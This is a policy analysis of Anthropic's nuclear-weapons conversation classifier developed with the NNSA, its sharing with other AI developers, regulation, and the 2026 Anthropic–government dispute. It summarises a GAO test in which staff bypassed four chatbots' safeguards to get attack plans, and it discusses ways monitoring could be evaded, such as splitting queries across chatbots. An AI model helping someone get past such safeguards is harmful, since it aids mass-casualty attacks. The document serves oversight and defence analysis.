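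The secrecy is partly deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers with a programme on AI and nuclear risk, warns in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on the subject can create "information and attention hazards", meaning they may reveal something useful or draw attention to a possibility people had overlooked. Experts therefore review its work before release. This is reasonable, but it makes the lack of published evidence of uplift a poor reason to think there is none.

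### What the models of 2026 can do

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry, most of them on a version without the usual safeguards, give some idea of which kinds of help a modern model is good at. Specialists in biological defence found it particularly good at mastering the literature and connecting different fields. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge.

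The model was weaker at producing new ideas. Chemists found that it had difficulty going beyond the published literature on threats without special prompting. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones.

If the same pattern holds for nuclear subjects, assembling public information is the more immediate concern, and Khlaaf's argument about secrets does not rule it out. But the pattern may not hold, because much of the most useful nuclear information is secret and the physical obstacles are greater.

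AI's weakness at new ideas may not last either. By late 2026 AI had solved major open problems in mathematics, which made doubts based on its failures at basic mathematics much less convincing. But a computer can check a mathematical proof from start to finish, whereas designers of nuclear weapons have relied on explosive tests and on simulations compared with the test results. A model might produce a new design, but the user would struggle to know whether it worked.

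### The GAO's test of chatbot safeguards

A government test in 2026 showed that people could get past the safeguards of popular chatbots, but it did not include a nuclear or radiological scenario. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran the test that spring and, according to its web page, released the results on 18 November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They used two scenarios chosen with experts: a vehicle bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid.

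All four chatbots produced plans that the GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the staff always got around them with common techniques. The GAO assigned each chatbot to one scenario at random and did not reveal which was which.

The test is most relevant to dirty bombs, because they also use conventional explosives. It provides almost no evidence about nuclear weapons, for which a plan is a much smaller part of the task. The GAO also set out to learn whether chatbots would provide usable plans. To measure uplift, it would have had to compare those plans with ones people made using only a search engine.

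The results do support some kind of monitoring. If users can get around refusals with common techniques, a developer needs another way to detect those users. The GAO's staff triggered each platform's safeguards before they succeeded, and a separate monitor could use such triggers as warning signs even after the chatbot had started to cooperate.

### Building safeguards ahead of the danger

The recent history of biological risk supports Anthropic's case for preparing early. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Thirteen months later it treated Mythos 5 as able to give such help, and thought the model could save even experts substantial time. About 16 months passed between the NNSA's first tests of Claude and the announcement of the classifier. A company that waited for proof of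 danger before starting work on a similar classifier could have a dangerous model in public use for a year or more.

Khlaaf's broader objection, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, is that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Preparing for a future risk can justify almost any safeguard, since no present evidence can show that the safeguard is unnecessary. The argument for preparing is more convincing if a company states in advance what it expects to happen and what would change its mind.

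This is close to what Stephenson asked for, and Anthropic's published policies provide only part of it. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic described two levels of CBRN risk. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon. At the higher level, it could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. Anthropic did not say in the card which obstacles to a nuclear weapon a model might remove for either group.

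By June 2026 the equivalent levels covered only chemical and biological weapons. A separate level concerned AI that could greatly accelerate research in fields including "weapons development", which might include nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have left the nuclear judgment to the government, but outsiders can't tell what finding would lead Anthropic to conclude that the danger had arrived.

Anthropic could describe its risk model without revealing anything sensitive. It could say, for example, whether it worries more about a lone amateur, a terrorist group that has stolen material, or engineers in a state programme. Each would need different help and might talk to a chatbot differently, so the answer would also show whether the classifier is designed to detect the right people.

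### Do such partnerships expose sensitive data?

Khlaaf's second objection is that such partnerships could give largely unregulated private companies access to very sensitive national security data. The published record of this project shows little sign of that. The NNSA tested Claude on a government system, where its questions could stay secret. It gave Anthropic the unclassified list of indicators, example prompts, feedback on the classifier, and high-level results from its tests.

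The record comes mainly from Anthropic, and neither it nor the NNSA has published the terms of their partnership. Even the unclassified list is sensitive. The objection would be much stronger if a later project trained a company's commercial models on classified weapons data.

Khlaaf's first objection could create pressure in that direction, because if tests of a model without secrets prove too little, one remedy is to use more secret material. Anthropic might also want classified indicators to catch the experts the present list probably misses. The NNSA could do some of this work without giving Anthropic more data, by training and testing an experimental model in its own facilities and destroying it afterwards. It would then have to decide how much of the result to tell the company.

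## August 2025 to December 2026: Offering the method to other AI developers

If Anthropic bans someone for asking Claude about bomb-making, that person can still use another company's chatbot. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it offered to help other companies build similar protection but was vague about what they would receive.

### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic wrote that it would share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. It hoped the partnership would be a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. In the same post, it wrote that it was "making these resources available" to other leading AI companies, but it did not list the resources. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Gault reported in WIRED in October 2025 that the classifier itself was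 on offer. In the same article, Anthropic's Marina Favaro said she hoped it would become a "voluntary industry standard".

The project produced four things that another company might want.

| Item | Who would probably have to agree | Did Anthropic offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The method for turning an agency's list into a tested classifier | Anthropic | Yes, in its announcement |
| The list of risk indicators | The NNSA | Not explicitly; the words "in partnership with NNSA" suggest that each company would ask the agency |
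| The synthetic test prompts | Anthropic and the NNSA, which supplied the original examples | Possibly, as one of the "resources" |
| The classifier itself | Anthropic and the NNSA | Yes, according to WIRED; FedScoop's report points the same way, but the announcement does not mention it |

Anthropic clearly offered only the method, which is the least valuable of the items. The announcement describes the main steps, but a company can't follow them without a list of indicators.

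The classifier would be worth far more, but Anthropic would find it awkward to give away. If it is a fine-tuned version of Claude, sharing it would give a competitor a Claude model. If Anthropic kept the classifier on its own servers, the competitor would have to send its users' conversations there. Someone with a copy could also work out roughly what indicators are on the list by trying thousands of questions and checking the labels. The NNSA might therefore want to restrict the classifier as tightly as the list.

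### How Forum members share information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. An offer made through the Forum therefore reached most of the largest American developers, but not Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement on exchanging safety information that all the members signed in March 2025. Participation is voluntary and limited to members. They may tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to break into or tamper with models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with nuclear weapons. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways around models' safeguards.

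These categories cover problems rather than solutions. A member could use the agreement to warn the others that its newest model had become better at weapons physics, but a classifier does not clearly belong in any category. The members seem to have interpreted the agreement broadly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published a year later, reported that they had also shared "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use questions about cybersecurity and biology, but the update did not mention a nuclear equivalent.

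The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a March 2025 proposal to divide information from biological safety tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private. The proposal reflected the members' preliminary thinking. A similar approach could work for the nuclear project. Anthropic could publish its method and error counts, show the test prompts to trusted experts, and limit the list to companies the NNSA had approved.

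### The Forum's nuclear research

The Frontier Model Forum set up its programme on AI and nuclear risk around the time of Anthropic's offer. A mid-2025 copy of its website menu lists programmes on biology, cybersecurity, AI security and safety frameworks, but none on nuclear risk. The offer may have prompted the new programme, but the Forum was already holding workshops that year with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and may have planned the programme before August.

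The workshops led to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), a six-page paper published in January that covers a different danger from the one the classifier was built to detect. Experts at the workshops said it was hard to make progress on nuclear risk without access to highly classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by studying the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities instead of weapons development. It found that AI might help an attacker combine scattered public information about a site, plan the attack, and deceive the staff.

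The NNSA's indicators might not catch such an attacker, because questions about a site's guards or deliveries need not mention weapons. The Forum writes that nuclear security involves little specialist knowledge that is harmful by itself, compared with biology and chemistry. The danger is that someone could learn about a particular site's defences. Since attackers lack nuclear material more than they lack knowledge, the Forum suggests that strengthening those defences may be a better use of effort than focusing on what AI models can do.

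If that is right, the classifier addresses the smaller part of the problem. But the Forum's reasoning applies best to groups without material. A group that had already stolen some would need the kind of help the NNSA's indicators are meant to detect.

The paper links to Anthropic's account of the classifier as an example of a possible safeguard, but refers to classifiers that "flag keywords". This is misleading because a keyword filter could not distinguish a bomb-maker from a student.

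### What other developers have done

Neither the Forum's nuclear paper nor its progress report names a second company that has adopted the classifier or received the NNSA's list. This is weak evidence that none has, because the NNSA had been testing Claude for at least seven months before Axios reported it, and the agency has little reason to announce which companies hold a controlled list.

According to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, frontier developers have arranged for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to test their models before release. The government's nuclear weapons specialists, however, mostly work for the Department of Energy. OpenAI has a connection to that department through Los Alamos, an NNSA laboratory. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer there for work that includes nuclear security,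 and OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to advise on safety. The agreement covered the laboratory's own use of AI, not monitoring of the public's conversations, but having staff with clearances would make it easier for OpenAI to handle the NNSA's list.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, covers 12 developers, including xAI and all six Forum members named above. Their policies set thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and describe the protections that apply once a model reaches them. Having such a policy doesn't mean that a company has a nuclear filter. OpenAI, for example, chose to research nuclear risk instead of measuring it with each major release.

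AI developers already use much of what a nuclear monitor would need, though. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, lists monitoring among five current practices for preventing the misuse of AI in cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company such as OpenAI, which already screens conversations about biology in two stages, would mainly need a reliable description of a worrying nuclear conversation.

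### What a second company would have to do

A company that wanted to copy Anthropic's method would first have to get the list. The NNSA would presumably want to know who would see it and where the company would store it. Depending on the list's legal status, the company might also have to keep it from foreign employees, which would be difficult for an AI developer with an international staff. A foreign developer might not get the list at all. After the 2026 federal order against Anthropic, a newcomer also could not count on Anthropic to introduce it to the agency.

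The company would next have to fit the classifier to its own systems. How hard this is depends on the design, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If the classifier is an ordinary language model that is given the indicators along with each conversation, another company could reproduce it in days with its own model. If Anthropic trained a model on examples, the other company would need those examples or have to generate new ones. If the classifier is a probe of Claude's internal computations, it would be useless on any other model. The spokesperson's claim that others could easily implement the tool is most plausible for the first design.

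A developer that copied the classifier exactly would still need to set its own threshold. A developer whose customers are mostly engineers would see more technical questions than one whose customers mostly want help with essays, so the same threshold would produce more false flags. Each developer could run the classifier on its own traffic for a few weeks without acting on the results, then have staff read a sample of the flags and adjust the threshold.

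Reviewing the flags could cost more than running the classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, a chatbot with 10 million nuclear conversations a month would need about 52 full-time reviewers, at five minutes a flag. If a second stage removed 99% of the false flags, one reviewer could check the rest in about 91 hours a month. A company that adopted the classifier would therefore need a second stage to keep costs down. Anthropic has published its method for that stage, hierarchical summarization, so other companies could copy it without the NNSA's permission.

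The company would then need someone to check the results. The NNSA did this for Anthropic over several rounds, and doing the same for five or six companies would take up the time of specialists whose main work is elsewhere. The companies could reduce this work by sharing harmless test prompts, such as students' questions about reactors. These are not sensitive, so the Forum could collect several thousand for every member to use, enough to measure false positive rates far lower than Anthropic's own test could. The NNSA would then only have to write, protect and occasionally replace the concerning prompts. It would need to replace them because companies that kept adjusting their classifiers to the same prompts would eventually score well on those but not necessarily on others.

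### One list, the same blind spots

If every company used the same list, a subject the NNSA left out would be missing from every company's monitoring. Suppose two companies' classifiers each miss 5.2% of concerning conversations, and someone asks both chatbots the same concerning question. If the errors are unrelated, both classifiers will miss the question about 0.3% of the time (0.052 × 0.052). If all the errors come from gaps in the shared list, both will miss it 5.2% of the time, so the second classifier adds nothing. Someone who found a gap in one company's monitoring could use it at all the others.

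The real figure would probably lie between these two, because different models make different mistakes even with the same instructions. Companies could reduce the overlap in their mistakes by adding indicators of their own and telling each other about conversations they had missed. A shared list with known gaps is still better than no list, which may be the alternative for a company without weapons specialists.

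A shared list also does not help detect a person who divides a project among several chatbots, because each company would see only a few questions that looked harmless. To see the pattern, the companies would have to compare information about users, which raises privacy problems. The Forum's agreement lets members share information about "potential threat actors", but in connection with attacks on the models themselves. That provision may not cover a customer who asks suspicious questions about uranium.

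### Models that anyone can download

The offer is of little use for AI models that people run themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer doesn't see those conversations, and users can leave any filter that comes with the model switched off.

Downloadable models generally trail the best closed models by months rather than years, so if a closed model became able to give serious help with a nuclear weapon, a downloadable one might follow within months. The lag in weapons knowledge could be longer or shorter than the general lag.

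Monitoring would still catch some people. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could run a classifier on their traffic. Others will use a well-known chatbot because it is convenient or because they don't expect to be monitored. The people most likely to escape detection are those careful enough to run their own model or look for a host that doesn't monitor, and they may also be the most capable.

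A developer can build some protection into the model itself. GovAI's survey separates measures that developers apply while people use a model, such as monitoring, from changes to the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data or training it to refuse. Changes to the model remain when someone downloads it, although users can sometimes undo them with further training. Filtering the data is difficult for nuclear subjects because reactors and bombs share so much physics. Removing all of that physics would leave a model that couldn't help with nuclear engineering coursework, while removing only texts about weapons would leave most of the underlying science in the data. The Frontier Model Forum considers filtering promising but its effectiveness an open question.

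A developer can also decide not to release the weights. This decision matters more than most because a company can fix a faulty classifier the next day but cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as one of the regulatory gaps to fill.

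### Voluntary sharing or required safeguards

Anthropic's offer depends on other companies wanting to accept it. A company that declines saves money, avoids complaints about surveillance, and may never have to explain its decision.

In 2026 the US government mostly took a voluntary approach too. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September, the heads of several technology companies agreed at the White House to commitments that included strong internal controls and outside audits. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objected that nobody could enforce them. The only specific dangers in Steinbock's summary of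 the accord are cyber and biological.

Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards. They argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and that the government should set the rules. Their case is particularly strong for nuclear risk, because the government has the specialists and the secrets. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, note that companies usually learn of serious AI risks long before governments can respond, which is a reason to let companies take the lead on AI risks in general.

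Proposals for required safeguards differ on whether they would cover nuclear weapons. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) named nuclear threats alongside biological, chemical and cyber ones. Anthropic (2026) left nuclear threats out of its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, ten months after it offered its nuclear safeguard to the industry. The company proposed requiring the largest developers to test their models, publish the results and pay for independent evaluation, but only for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three worse. It chose risks that it considered severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, and wrote that the list might change.

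*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, goes further. Under its plan, federal agencies and DOE's national laboratories would write a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled partly on DOE's categories for nuclear hazards, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to the models, and check that the safeguards were good enough. The document names no author and is separate from the similarly titled proposal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), which Senator Maria Cantwell released in October.

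| | Anthropic's offer (2025) | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | The unsigned framework (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes, as weapons of mass destruction |
| Who sets the standard | Each company, with the NNSA's advice | Mostly each company, within legal requirements | Federal agencies and laboratories |
| Who checks | The NNSA, if it agrees to | Independent evaluators and a government agency | Federal examiners inside the company |
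| Possible penalties | None | Fines or a ban on releasing new models | Civil liability for hiding serious risks, in the section on military and intelligence AI |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Department of Energy an even larger role. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, companies would have to comply with the department's testing programme before releasing a model, or pay heavy daily fines. Since the NNSA is part of the department, its specialists could test every covered model without needing an invitation from the developer.

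A legal requirement would cover companies that ignore Anthropic's offer, but it could also produce filters that exist mainly to satisfy the law. If the law required a 95% detection rate, a company could meet it by testing on easy prompts. Examiners inside the company could prevent this by planting difficult prompts in live traffic and counting how many the filter caught. They would need clearances and help from the NNSA to write such prompts.

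People may speak more freely under voluntary arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum points out in a paper on information sharing that a developer can tell an agency about an early, uncertain red-team finding without any formal duty to report it. Companies might be less willing to do so if the same officials could fine them. The NNSA's work with Anthropic relied on this kind of cooperation, and a law could preserve some of it by assigning testing and enforcement to different agencies.

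## 2026: The break between Anthropic and the US government

On 27 February 2026, six months after Anthropic announced the classifier, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The order followed a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded use for every lawful purpose and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused.

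The dispute involved nuclear weapons but apparently not the classifier. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an Exchange Monitor article, reports that Anthropic's condition about human involvement covered both nuclear and conventional weapons. The Washington Post reported that the standoff reached its crisis point over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. These disagreements were about the government's own use of Claude. The classifier monitors the public's use, an area where Anthropic and the NNSA had been working together.

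### What the order covered at the Energy Department

Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The Energy Department had several uses to review. On the day of the order, Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* that Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. In December 2025, Anthropic had also announced a multi-year partnership with the department under the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science that could affect all 17 national laboratories.

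A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the classifier. That month, Fast Company reported fears that the break would harm nuclear safety research.

A ban on using Anthropic's technology would stop red teaming, which requires NNSA staff to use Claude. The agency could still send Anthropic a revised list of indicators, or check the labels on a set of test prompts, without using any Anthropic product. A cautious official might have stopped that work too, since the president had just accused the company of endangering national security. The order did not apply to the classifier itself, which Anthropic runs on its own systems.

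### Two lawsuits under two laws

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March. It needed two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws to label it a supply chain risk, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts on security grounds.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
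| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a label under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A label under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the order | 8 April: the judges left the label in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Meaning for the Energy Department | The order it was following was unlawful | No direct effect, because the label covers Pentagon work |

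The California case matters more for the nuclear work because the defendants included the Energy Department and its secretary, Chris Wright. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred the "Defendant Agencies" from carrying out the February order while the case continued. The Energy Department posted the injunction on its website, which suggests it considered itself bound. The government appealed, but the wider ban was still blocked on 8 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The order to drop Anthropic was therefore enforceable against the department for only about four weeks.

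In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She rejected a separation-of-powers claim. According to Law & Crime, she also rejected some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or "only interim measures".

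The Energy Department may have been one of those agencies, since it had said only that it was reviewing its contracts. That would formally be a loss for Anthropic but mildly good news for the partnership, because it would mean the department had not made a final decision to cut the company off.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged the NNSA to resume work on the classifier. The ruling stops the government from punishing Anthropic, but the agency had helped voluntarily and could still decline for ordinary reasons, such as a staff shortage.

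In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for Defense Department work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports her view that the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data, rather than for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists it as ongoing in November.

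The NNSA makes the Pentagon's warheads but belongs to the Energy Department, so this ruling does not directly restrict it. The ruling could have some effect on the laboratories because they also do research for the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the label applies only when a customer uses Claude "as a direct part of contracts" with that department. On this reading, a Livermore physicist could use Claude for energy research but not for a Pentagon contract, and the NNSA could still test whether Claude would help someone build a nuclear bomb.

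### Whether the nuclear work stopped

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have said publicly whether the testing or the classifier work stopped, continued or resumed. The NNSA's latest known comment is its March statement, and the result of the department's review does not appear to be public.

Some of the work may have ended before the dispute. In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic listed the classifier among "past projects" with the Energy Department. But the list also included the introduction of Claude at Livermore, where Claude was still available two months later. Anthropic may have meant only that both projects had already produced something.

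If the work was still under way in February, the NNSA probably paused at least the testing until the injunction. The testing could legally have resumed in late March. Anthropic's staff still had their security clearances when the company sued, so they could have discussed classified matters with the agency.

By October, Anthropic's relations with civilian agencies had clearly improved. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven companies, including Anthropic, had committed a total of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Anthropic committed $150 million to the Genesis Mission over three years, according to *Partnerships*, a list of the company's announcements. The list also includes an October agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government.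 The agency had ended an earlier deal with Anthropic on the day of Trump's order.

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, so it was evidently willing to work with Anthropic again. This makes it more likely that the NNSA could resume the nuclear work, but is weak evidence that the agency did so. Neither Wilkinson's report nor Anthropic's summary of its commitment mentions nuclear risk.

Relations with the military did not recover in the same way. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. This could make it harder to test Claude for nuclear risks, even though the NNSA is in another department. The NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret cloud, and Anthropic has less commercial reason to install its newest models on classified systems after losing most of the Pentagon's work there. The NNSA might have to arrange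 and pay for each installation itself.

### What the classifier loses without the NNSA

Anthropic can run the classifier without the agency's help. It can also change the threshold for flagging a conversation, write more harmless test prompts, and correct false alarms like those during the Middle East crisis, since none of this requires classified knowledge.

If the partnership ended, its unpublished terms might require Anthropic to give up the list of indicators. This would matter little if Anthropic had trained the classifier on examples, but a classifier that reads the list alongside each conversation could not work without it.

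Even if Anthropic keeps the list, it may become outdated because the way people use Claude changes, even though the physics of nuclear weapons does not. In 2024 the NNSA's testers were studying chatbots that mostly answered questions. By late 2026 people were giving models long tasks, such as writing and running software. Someone could ask for a large piece of technical work without discussing weapons in the way the testers expected. The NNSA would need to study such tasks and decide which new indicators to add.

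An invented example shows how this could weaken the classifier without anyone noticing. Suppose that a tenth of concerning conversations now take a form that the classifier always misses, and that it still detects 94.8% of the others:

0.9 × 94.8% ≈ 85%

The share of concerning conversations the classifier misses would rise from about 5% to 15%. But if Anthropic repeated the 2025 test, the classifier would still score 94.8%, because none of the old prompts would take the new form.

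Old prompts are more useful for checking a new version of the classifier. If Anthropic replaced the underlying model, it could run both versions on the same prompts and look for differences. It would not need the NNSA for this as long as the agency had already settled the labels. For new borderline prompts, Anthropic's staff would have to guess or find another expert. Academic physicists could help with some, but former weapons scientists must still protect the secrets they learned in government.

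Testing stronger models is the hardest part of the agency's work to replace, because it requires access to classified information. The agency was still evaluating Claude in August 2025, but Anthropic has since released several generations of much more capable models.

If the NNSA has not tested the newer models, Anthropic may not know how serious a missed conversation would be. A 5% miss rate might be acceptable for a model that provides little more than a library does, but not for one that can solve problems that stopped previous bomb-makers.

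### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's 2026 reports

A system card that Anthropic published in May 2025 had only one paragraph on nuclear risk, but it disclosed that the NNSA was providing high-level results. Several of Anthropic's main safety documents from 2026 have no comparable category for nuclear risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four catastrophic risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The company chose these categories in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles severe risks. It had presumably done most of the work before Trump's order on 27 February, so the break is unlikely to explain why the report has no nuclear category.

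Anthropic may still consider nuclear risk important despite the omission. It wrote that the report covers its highest priorities and that separate documents address legal requirements that go further. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers help with nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, so Anthropic may discuss nuclear risk in the documents it prepares to comply with that law.

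The automated research category might cover some nuclear work by states. In February Anthropic judged that the overall risk in this category was very low and that its best model was far from able to automate such research. But that judgment is of little use in assessing the risk from a small group trying to build a crude device, because the group would need help with known methods rather than a research programme. Anthropic's category for small groups seeking known weapons covers only chemical and biological ones.

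The same pattern continued in the autumn. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) describes the catastrophic-risk evaluations of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons, AI research, and the risk that a model acts in ways Anthropic did not intend. The contents page of the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists chemical and biological evaluations but has no nuclear heading.

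Anthropic may consider nuclear weapons a lower priority. If it has instead left the subject to the government, the gap is more worrying, because the government may have stopped testing. Anthropic could clarify this with a sentence in each system card stating whether the NNSA had tested the model. It disclosed the partnership in May 2025, so it should be able to say this without revealing any results.

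### The government's voluntary testing programme

In the summer of 2026, after Trump's June order on reviewing frontier models, the government started a voluntary programme for testing them. By late August, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, had a key role in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

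The NSA, not to be confused with the NNSA, is a Pentagon agency with expertise in communications and cybersecurity. The dispute with Anthropic had directly affected the NSA, parts of which lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). An agency can evidently lose the use of a model and still want to test it. The NNSA could likewise have a reason to examine Claude even if the Energy Department stopped using it.

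It is unclear whether the NNSA has a part in the programme. The agency's public mandate to test frontier models ended in June, when the White House replaced the 2024 memorandum. The Commerce Department also tests models, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by October had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A serious nuclear test would still need the Energy Department's specialists.

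The government might already be using those specialists in secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". If the measures include testing models for nuclear risks, the public may not learn of it.

A company that declines to join a voluntary programme may still face government pressure. Constantin reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. Such pressure could lead a company to submit a model for testing, but the NNSA would still have to draw up a current list of nuclear indicators and provide staff to check the classifier's labels.
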